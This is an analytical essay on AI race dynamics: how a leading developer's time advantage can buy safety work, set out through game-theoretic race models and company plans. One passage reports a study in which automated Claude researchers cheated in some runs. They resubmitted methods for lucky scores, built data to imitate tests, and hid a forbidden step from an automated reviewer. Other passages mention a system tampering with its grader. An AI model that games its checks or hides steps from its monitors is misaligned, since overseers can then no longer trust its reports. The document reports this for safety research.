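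Part of the trouble is that the simulated leader waits until it reaches the ceiling to slow down, when it could prepare earlier. Gan describes a policy in which the leader gives all its chips to safety research for the first 12 months and then follows its original path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so following that path a year later takes only an eighth of the leader's chips instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety. The leader stays under the ceiling throughout, and the chance of catastrophe from its own systems is 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

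Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months, which hardly any company could afford. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version is enough, in which the leader spends 7.5 months on safety first and customers lose about 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

The middle column of the table assumes that the first country to finish then ends the danger from the other's systems, for example by intervening against them. Gan says that the model does not establish this. In the right-hand column, the leader's pause achieves very little, since the follower goes through the whole dangerous period anyway. Slowing throughout does somewhat better there, partly because a slower leader gives the follower less to copy, so the follower also takes longer and has more time for its own safety research.

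### A safety tax that changes with capability

Making an AI system safe can take extra money or time, or make the product less useful. AI safety researchers call this burden a *safety tax*. A lead is one way for a developer to make room for the delay. The tax will probably change as systems improve.

The safety tax may be fairly low for AI about as capable as people, because such a system would find it hard to build up power of its own or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, and developers can watch for attempts. The tax may also be low for AI far beyond human ability, because by then researchers, many of them AI systems, will have had a lot of practice and may have worked out general methods for building safe minds. It would then be highest for systems somewhat smarter than people, which are strong enough to cause a catastrophe while the methods for controlling them are still new.

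During that period, AI may also speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure. If developers automated safety research sooner, making AI safe would take less extra time and effort. AI might also help rivals negotiate, which would make it easier for them to do the extra safety work even if a lot were needed. This picture is rough and based on argument, since no such systems exist to study.

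If the picture is right, it complicates the case for an early pause. Gan's scenario ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which is about when safety work would start to need the most time. A leader that used its whole lead on an early pause could reach that point with no time left. This would matter less if the knowledge from the pause still applied to the stronger systems. If much of it didn't, the leader would need more time and would have to get it through an agreement with its rivals.

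### Proposals to spend a lead

In April 2025 Amodei proposed using part of a national lead in AI to work on interpretability. He hoped export controls would give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, so that they could get interpretability working before they built truly powerful AI and still be the first to build it. The aim was a check, something like an MRI scan for AI, that would reliably find tendencies to deceive or seek power.

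Amodei expected interpretability to reach this standard within five to ten years, but thought powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Even a two-year delay from the later date would give researchers only until 2029, about four years after he wrote, which is still short of his lowest estimate. He argued that partial progress would still help, because each advance lets developers find more of a model's problems. Anthropic had also set the more ambitious goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

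Amodei thought a slowdown would be essentially impossible if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time. He doubted that even companies within democratic countries could slow down, given how much money was at stake, unless truly compelling evidence of danger appeared. About 17 months later, he was publicly calling on the industry to pace itself.

In October 2025, Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover under his plans, which range from ten years of lead time to almost none. He puts it at 7 percent with ten years and strong international cooperation, and at 75 percent in Plan E, where hardly anyone makes an effort. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how much he expects safety work to achieve given enough time.

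In Plan C, a company relies on its own lead of two to nine months. It can't expect to solve the whole problem in that time, so it aims for a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff, in which AI systems take over the safety work from people. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* starts from the same situation, where a responsible company is in front and its leaders would slow down for several months if they had to. In Plan D, the company does little, and a small team inside it tries to get useful safety research out of the models with limited computing power. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which makes the leaders and staff of AI companies especially important.

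### Whether a few months are enough

Those who favor spending a lead on safety work usually argue that AI will do most of the work, much faster than people. Three extra months might then be worth the loss of a lead, even if the problem would otherwise take five or ten years to solve. Gan notes that Amodei believes today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

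*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work separately on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and gaming a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Five copies of Claude worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on the small model for about half an hour and received a score based on several public tests. The copies never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general tasks.

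For each of the ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test that Claude hadn't worked towards. The gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. Claude's best method overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At that rate, a full two-day search with five copies costs less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training.

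The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. Claude could try repeatedly, while the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Claude's score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raises it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They do have some evidence from larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the trained model scored close to the released one on the ten faults. These scores don't measure faults outside those ten.

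If the results carry over to the strongest systems, a three-month pause leaves time for about 45 such searches in a row, and a rich company could run many more in parallel. But a developer hardly needs a pause for this, since it can fit a two-day search into its normal schedule. The months of a lead are more useful for problems that no public test can score, such as supervising a system whose work people can't judge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows. The study excluded these problems, partly because an automated researcher could make mistakes on them that nobody would notice.

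The fault in the opening example combines both kinds. Claude could search for a training method that makes the system stop tampering with its grader, and tests could show whether the tampering had become rarer. But the engineers still would not know whether the method had removed the tendency or only taught the system to hide it better.

Automated researchers also need watching. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 runs they monitored. Claude resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, built training data to imitate the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve its code. When a fault has a good test, a second test that the automated researcher has never seen can expose most such tricks. Without a good test, people have to judge the work by reading it, and Claude can produce methods much faster than they can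 read them.

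## How the size of a lead sets the winner's caution

A leading developer may have months available for safety work and still decide not to use them. Its choice depends on how close the next developer is and how much each minds losing. *Racing to the precipice* combines both factors into a single fraction, in a model that can be solved with school algebra.

### The race model

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets as how quickly the team could build the system without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and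 uses its system. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety, and a disaster is equally bad for every team.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

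The model measures capability and safety on the same scale, so its units can be converted into months, although the paper doesn't do this. If complete safety would delay a system by 15 months, a three-month lead equals 0.2 on that scale.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the second team's by *D* (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can draw level only by choosing *s* − *D*, because it has to make up the whole difference by skimping. By going a hair lower it wins, and gets about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

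*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. A leader that takes more care than *D*/*e* loses the race, and one that takes less adds to the danger without gaining anything. So the leader chooses

safety = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1

Suppose *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety of 0.3 and get a payoff of 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, the second team would get 0.2 whether it won or let the leader win, so it would have no reason to undercut.

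*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model and recovers the same result for the leader as a special case. The follower's safety in the next table comes from that paper.

| Enmity, with *D* = 0.2 | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
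| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

The leader's safety exceeds the follower's by exactly 0.2 in every row, so the leader uses its whole lead for precautions and wins narrowly. In the middle row, it takes six months' worth of precautions with a lead of only three months. It can do this and still win because the follower, which considers losing only half as bad as a disaster, takes three months' worth of its own.

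This makes *D*/*e* the most caution the leader can hope for. A follower that is certain to lose has nothing at stake in its choice of safety, so it might take no precautions. In that case, the leader couldn't go above 0.2 at any level of enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to set this possibility aside. In their version, luck gives the follower some chance of winning, so it has to choose a level of safety it would accept if it won. As the role of luck shrinks towards zero, the choices approach those in the table.

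### How many rivals, and how much they mind losing

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the second-placed team limits how cautious the leader can be. More teams still add danger, because they make it more likely that somebody is close behind. The paper draws each team's capability at random, evenly between 0 and a maximum μ. The average gap between the best and second best of *n* such draws is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is therefore 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

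The paper suggests encouraging teams to merge. By its logic, a merger helps the leader most if it removes the runner-up, because the leader's closest rival is then the team that was third.

The maximum μ also measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, teams usually differ in skill by more than any of them could gain by skimping on safety, so the race is safer. If μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

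Enmity depends on the size of the prize as well as on hostility, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They suppose that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They also expect little skimping on safety in a race to build the next fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because the loser would be only slightly worse off than the winner. For two AI companies, enmity would include the customers and investors that the loser expects to give up. Enmity falls if the companies agree to share the winnings, the kind of arrangement that Bova and colleagues study.

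Another model suggests that this contest for first place is most of the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies that each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. A common rule setting the share that is best for all three together would stretch the illustrative scenario from 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 percent.

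The companies in Gan's model go faster than the rule would allow for two reasons. Each wants the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90 percent of the difference in risk disappears. The contest accounts for less of the difference if Gan removes it after the other reason, and for an average of 65 percent over the two orders. In this model too, adding companies makes each one race harder.

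### What rivals know about each other

The most surprising result in *Racing to the precipice* is that teams behave more dangerously when they know more. Besides the case where every team knows every capability, the paper solves one where each team knows only its own and one where no team knows even that. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows everyone's |
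|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no information. A team with no information has the same chance of winning as every other team, and cutting its safety slightly raises that chance only slightly. But the cut makes a disaster more likely in all the cases where the team would have won anyway.

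A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is, because it expects to win without skimping on safety. The danger comes from a weak winner, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. With two teams, doubling μ cuts the chance that both fall below a given level to a quarter. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from having a second team close behind the leader, and doubling μ only about halves the chance of that. So when μ is large, meaning that skill matters a lot, public knowledge is usually more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability.

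The last row shows the opposite pattern. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can choose complete safety, but it knows this only if it can see its rival's position. Private knowledge also reverses the effect of extra teams if skill matters enough. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low skill.

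The leading AI companies are probably closest to the case of public knowledge, since they can test each other's released models. Judging by those models, the companies are within a few months of one another, and the paper's model predicts the least caution when the gap is that small. Unreleased models leave some doubt about who is ahead, and it isn't obvious from the paper whether that doubt helps.

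### When luck decides part of the race

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a probability. If two teams' scores differ by *k*, the one ahead wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *k*))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is a coin toss. At *m* = 6 a team that is 0.2 ahead wins 77 percent of the time, and as *m* grows without limit the original model returns.

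Luck usually makes the race safer, because a team that cuts corners can't be sure of gaining anything by it. The change is greatest for close rivals. Two equally capable teams take no precautions in the original model, but with *m* = 6 and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety of 0.33. Public knowledge is dangerous because of close rivals, so luck also affects whether public or private knowledge is riskier. In a simulation with two countries, an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 and less risky when it is below that.

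Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge of the Soviet total would have removed the reason to hurry. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, gave the United States a reason to hurry. It showed the American government that it was narrowly behind in a race it had not been treating as urgent, and President Eisenhower made the delayed American satellite programme a priority again.

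Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the atomic bomb to show how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States spent heavily and went ahead with its first test despite fears that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and each has other explanations.

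If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities might help early on and do harm later. A developer would first have to know how decisive its race is, and nobody has a measure of that. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident competitors are that further investment will bring success. AI companies have recently been very confident of this.

### Whether one developer's caution spreads

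*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from resources instead of capability. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. If the same total budget is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

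Above a certain number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. A firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win, Dziuda explains in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. This could be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

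The same threshold determines whether giving firms more resources is a good idea. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can still lower the danger when there are few firms, because those firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but they increase the danger when there are many. A policy that limits every developer's computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few competitors.

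UChicago Harris also reports that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. This seems to contradict the original race model, where a leader that is too careful gets overtaken.

The version with luck shows how both can be true. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't work through the following example, but it comes from their equations, with *D* = 0.2, an enmity of 1 and *m* = 6:

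| | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader wins safely | Follower wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0.41 | 0.28 | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| Leader commits to 0.6 first | 0.60 | 0.37 | 27% | 20% | 53% |

The leader's commitment makes the follower more likely to win. The follower then has more to lose from causing a disaster and less need to skimp on safety, so it becomes more careful, though only by about half as much as the leader. The leader wins less often (45 percent of the time instead of 60), but it is more likely to both win and survive.

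The leader would do even better by breaking its word. If the follower has settled on 0.37, the leader can drop back to about 0.47 and raise its chance of a safe win to 30 percent. A follower that expects this won't slow down because of an announcement alone.

If luck plays no part, the leader loses the race by making the same commitment, because the follower can win with a safety level of just under 0.4. The chance of disaster still falls from 80 to about 60 percent, because the follower no longer has to abandon all precautions to keep pressure on the leader. A leader that cares more about safety than winning might accept this, but one that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster would not.

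How far rivals slow down therefore depends on how the prize is structured. In Gan's model of three companies, when one adopts the pace that would be best for all, the other two slow only part of the way. Gan adds that under other prize structures, the rivals' response may not reinforce the first company's restraint at all.

### Is there a prize worth racing for?

All these models give some advantage to whoever gets there first. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that policymakers greatly exaggerate this advantage. They write about the United States and China, but much of their argument also applies to companies. They say AI development has no finish line, because each new system is followed by another. Knowledge also spreads to competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable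 model four months later. Customers can also easily switch to a cheaper or more convenient model, so the leader doesn't gain a lasting hold on the market.

Arbel and Tokson consider whether a lead might last because AI improves itself and the leader's advantage compounds. They doubt that this would continue for long, because returns to research usually diminish and progress would run into shortages of chips and electricity, and the leader's competitors may be better able to supply both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated, and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

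At the other extreme, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race for AGI in which governments see coming second as an infinite loss, so they give up safety for speed even though a failure would ruin all of them.

The race model applies even if the prize is temporary, as long as losing is worse than winning. The enmity, *e*, measures how much worse. Arbel and Tokson accept that a technical advance can bring a temporary military advantage and that an American lead is worth having. In the model's terms, they are saying that *e* is small, which would be good for safety. With *e* at 0.1, a leader takes full precautions if its lead, *D*, is at least 0.1, which is a month and a half if those precautions take 15 months. But even a modest prize can produce dangerous behaviour if the competitors are close enough, since a leader only three weeks ahead would take just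 half the precautions.

The competitors' own view of the prize also matters in the model. A company that considers only its own profits can't lose more than everything it has, so falling behind for good might look nearly as bad to it as a catastrophe. Arbel and Tokson complain that American officials act as if they were in a race they have to win. If Arbel and Tokson are right about the facts, the officials' mistake has the same effect as a real prize, and persuading them otherwise would lower *e* and make the race safer.

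Their argument is weakest for the systems the race model was designed for. They concede that an AI far beyond human ability could bring enormous strategic advantages, and object that building one before anyone can align it would be reckless. That is a reason not to race, but it doesn't show that the advantages of winning would be small.

### Where the model is too simple

A developer may also prefer to let someone else go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early, as in the race model, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experiments. A follower that expects to learn this way has less reason to undercut a careful leader.

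The model also assumes that safety work only slows a developer down, which is wrong for some precautions. A customer who pays for working code wouldn't want a system that tampers with its grader, as the one in the opening example did. Fixing that fault makes the product better, so a developer would do it even with a rival close behind. The fraction *D*/*e* matters for the precautions left once the profitable ones are in place, such as spending another month looking for a fault that nobody has yet seen.

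In other respects the model is too optimistic, because it counts only the winner's safety when a follower's system can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which overall safety depends on both teams. If the two count equally, enmity is 1 and neither team knows any capabilities, each team chooses half as much safety as before, unless it could already choose complete safety. Each team's precautions still slow it down as much as before, but it now gets only part of the benefit.

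Finally, each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and can't revise it. Real developers release models every few months and watch what their rivals do in between, so a leader can slow down a little, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't.

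## When a leader slows and its rival can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms see each other's capability and can change speed at any moment, so a leader can slow down and then react to what its rival does. The same slowdown can be a mistake or a good move for the leader, depending on what the rival does once it has caught up. Fudenberg and Koh also solve a version with hidden internal models, where pacing is harder to sustain.

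### Profit and danger in the model

The firms' top speed is one unit of capability per unit of time, and the safety threshold rises at a slower, fixed speed, *g*. A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA* − *βB*)

Here *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, a firm earns 22 percent more when its capability rises by 0.1, and about 10 percent less when its rival's does. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to slow down is danger.

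Once the more capable firm passes the safety threshold, and only then, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. In the examples below, the hazard rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold. The firms care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

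The hazard keeps rising during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as the actual, rising hazard does.

### Three levels of danger

A firm that paces moves at speed *g* instead of 1, so it gives up 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time. If it slows alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*α*. If both firms slow, each loses less, because its rival's slower progress gives it back (1 − *g*)*β*. The net cost to each is then (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). These two costs are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. The middle column gives them for *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5:

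| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing; the firms can't sustain pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing; all-out racing is not an equilibrium |

At low hazard, both firms do better racing together than pacing together. If they are level at the threshold and pacing, either can start racing. Its rival can't go faster than it does, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. No promise by the rival can remove that temptation. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only outcome, even when they can reward or punish each other for past behaviour.

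At intermediate hazard, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Each firm's best reply is to race if it expects the other to race whatever happens, and to pace if it expects the other to pace once they are level. The cutoffs that bound this range of hazards are (1 − *g*)*β* apart, so the range shrinks as rivals do each other less damage.

When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. It can stay at the safety threshold, where there is no danger, until the rival catches up. A firm that is level with its rival can't do this, because if it slows, the other keeps advancing the frontier and the danger stays the same. A lead is therefore valuable for safety in its own right when the hazard is high enough, because it lets one firm decide how dangerous the frontier is.

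Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. At *g* = 0.9 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because pacing then slows a firm only a little. Higher risk and more patient firms also favour pacing, since a patient firm gives more weight to the large hazards late in a race. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can move.

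### A slowdown that pays only if the rival joins in

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example from the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate, *r*, of 3. The leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the safety threshold, and the follower's is 0.10. If the leader slows to 0.5, the speed at which the threshold rises, while the follower races at 1, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, when both have reached 0.30.

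The leader runs no risk while it waits, and its profit stays flat because the gains from its own progress exactly offset the losses from its rival's. Racing for the same 0.2 units of time would raise its profit by 22 percent, with about a 6 percent chance of disaster.

Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on the firms' behaviour afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh give the first two values in this table, and their formula gives the third. All are measured per unit of the leader's initial profit rate:

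| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 |
| Leader paces until the follower catches up, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Leader paces until the follower catches up, then both pace | 0.370 |

The profit the leader earns while it waits is worth 0.150 in both slowdowns. The slowdowns differ in value only because of what comes afterward, which is worth 0.345 per unit of profit if the firms race and 0.4 if they pace. This later value counts at only 55 percent because the leader has to wait for it.

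If a leader uses up its lead on safety work while its rival is committed to racing, it gets a short safe period and then resumes the race from a worse position. If the rival will also slow down once the two are level, using up the lead ends the race. So to work out what its lead is worth, a leader has to consider both how many months of safety it would gain and what its rival will do when the lead is gone.

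The leader doesn't have to be very sure that the rival will pace after catching up. Suppose the leader plans to race if the rival doesn't pace. By the same equations, slowing down is the better choice if the leader thinks the chance of the rival pacing is above about 17 percent. This figure shouldn't be applied to real companies, because it assumes a discount rate of 3, at which a firm values profit 0.2 units of time away at 45 percent less than profit today. If 0.2 units stood for a few months, no real investor would be that impatient, and more patient firms would find pacing more attractive.

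### Why a bigger lead can make slowing less attractive

In the one-shot race model, a bigger lead lets the winner take more precautions. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can make the leader less willing to slow down, because the follower has further to go and the leader must pace alone for longer before the two can pace together. In the intermediate range, pacing alone is worth less to the leader than racing, and only the joint pacing that follows makes up for the difference.

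The equations for the example give these results for different gaps:

| Capability gap | Value of racing | Value of slowing if the rival then paces | Chance of the rival pacing that makes slowing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.345 | 0.383 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 0.345 | 0.353 | 48% |
| 0.30 | 0.345 | 0.344 | None is high enough |

Fudenberg and Koh prove part of this in general. When the frontier is above the safety threshold, a larger gap never makes a leader pause if it would have raced with a smaller one. By this reasoning, the people in Washington who told Qian they wanted a bigger lead before slowing down might find slowing less appealing once they had it.

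The follower races until it catches up, even in the equilibrium where both firms end up pacing. Slowing down sooner would only delay catching up and give the leader more reason to keep racing. In this model, therefore, both firms slow down only after the leader has given up its entire lead. The model leaves out bargaining, though a real leader might want something in return before giving up its lead.

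### Racing first, or never pausing

A leader that is already past the safety threshold has a harder choice, because its present system remains dangerous while it waits. If it is 0.1 units above a threshold that rises at 0.5 per unit of time, it must stand still for 0.2 units of time to become safe. When safety is far behind, the leader would give up so much growth and face so much danger while waiting that it prefers to race forever, even against a rival that would pace with it at the threshold.

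When safety is closer, the leader may do best to race a little further and then stop. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which safety advances at a rate of 0.9. If the leader pauses at once, safety catches up with it before the follower does, and the leader then paces while the follower closes the rest of the gap. If the leader races first, it keeps its full advantage for longer, because the gap stays the same while it races. When it stops, the follower catches up before safety does, and the two wait together for the threshold and then pace.

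This delay makes sense only if danger increases gradually, so that the next step adds little of it. If the danger jumps to a fixed level at the threshold and stays there, a leader that intends to slow down at all does so immediately. In the model, the follower knows which kind of leader it faces, but in practice a company that races now and plans to pause later looks much like one that will never pause.

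### Safety that advances by itself

In this model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. The leader can wait for safety to improve, but it can't use the engineers and chips freed by a slowdown to make safety improve faster. The model therefore leaves out the main reason earlier sections gave for spending a lead.

The omission matters a good deal in the example. Fudenberg and Koh don't consider the case where the leader's slowdown speeds up safety progress while it lasts. Their equations imply that an increase in that speed from 0.5 to just over 0.55 would make slowing worthwhile even against a rival that always races. This increase of about a tenth would affect the leader's decision as much as a 17 percent chance that the rival also slows. The omission could also bias the result the other way, if safety researchers need stronger models to work on and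 a pause holds those models back.

Safety research could also encourage companies to race. In Gan's three-company model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*), making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies did not speed up. But because each month of delay now prevents less danger, they raise the share of their chips used for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite effect because their firms can settle at a safe speed, which rises with faster safety progress, while Gan's companies have no safe speed because every step carries some danger.

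### When stopping is permanent

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that both firms advance at full speed until they stop, and that a firm that has stopped cannot restart. The danger comes only from developing a more advanced system, not from using it, so it ends when the last firm stops. In Gan's terms, this model has only step hazard, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has only state hazard.

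If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition can push the technology only up to a ceiling. This is the point where, for two equally advanced firms, the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the hazard. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then want to stop too. There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

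One of the paper's examples has firms competing for shares of a market that grows with their own technology. If the shares are fixed, both limits are at about 1.0 on the scale of technology, and the chance of disaster by then is 22 percent. If a firm's share depends on how far ahead it is, then with one of the paper's settings the floor rises to 1.9 and the ceiling to 3.5. The chance of disaster before the firms stop is then between 44 and 78 percent. (The paper gives the formulas for the limits and the hazard, from which these figures follow.)

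Below the ceiling, the firms can't both stop at the same point, because each would gain by going on a little after the other had stopped for good. They either reach the ceiling together or stop one after the other. If they stop one after the other, the first to stop accepts falling behind because stopping early makes its rival stop sooner. Once the rival is well ahead, it has less market share left to win, and the growing danger outweighs the gain.

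Stopping first also requires some trust, since the rival might be a firm that never stops. In another of the paper's examples, where detection is immediate, a firm does better by stopping first if there is at least a 4.7 percent chance that the rival will stop in response. Below that threshold, in every equilibrium, both firms race until disaster strikes. The threshold is this low because a joint stop removes all further danger, and these firms are patient enough to value the long safe future that follows. The threshold is higher when detection is slower.

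If the danger persisted after the firms stopped, their incentives would change. Stopping would protect them only from further increases in the hazard, so a level firm would stop only once its proportional profit gain had fallen to

growth of the hazard / (discount rate + hazard)

Only a growing hazard could stop the race, so a high but constant one never would. Raising the hazard everywhere by the same amount would prolong the race, because firms already in great danger have less of a future to protect. In the market-share example, the ceiling of 3.5 would disappear. A frightening level of risk may therefore not be enough to make companies stop.

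The ceiling also holds only if stopping is permanent. If firms can restart, threats to resume could keep a race going past the ceiling, or could support an agreement to stop much earlier. AI companies can restart, so the ceiling is at best a rough guide to how far they would go.

### Three causes of excess speed

None of these results shows how much of a company's hurry comes from fear of its rivals. In the model of three companies, Gan separates this from two other causes, impatience and disregard for the harm done to others. A month of delay is worthwhile to a company only if it lowers the total hazard by enough, and Gan calculates how much each cause adds to that requirement:

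| Cause | Required reduction in hazard for a month of delay |
|---|---|
| Impatience, because profits come a month later | 0.25 points |
| Harm to others, because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.50 points |
| The contest for the prize, because a delay lowers the chance of winning | 7.5 points |
| Total | 8.3 points |

If a common rule served all three companies, impatience would be the only reason not to wait, and any month of delay that lowered the hazard by at least 0.25 points would be worthwhile. The contest part assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company with that lead over two level rivals would have a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all three were level.

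Gan then removes the causes and lets the companies choose again:

| Causes still present | Share of chips for capability research | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Impatience and the contest | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Impatience and harm to others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Impatience only (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

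(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula. The 6 percent applies if safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of chips, and the chance under a common rule falls to 4.1 percent if that share rises to 25 percent.)

Removing only the harm to others more than halves the risk, even though that harm looks small in the first table. Harm to others and the contest multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize. The contest therefore accounts for more than 90 percent of the avoidable risk if Gan removes it first, but 39 percent if Gan removes it second.

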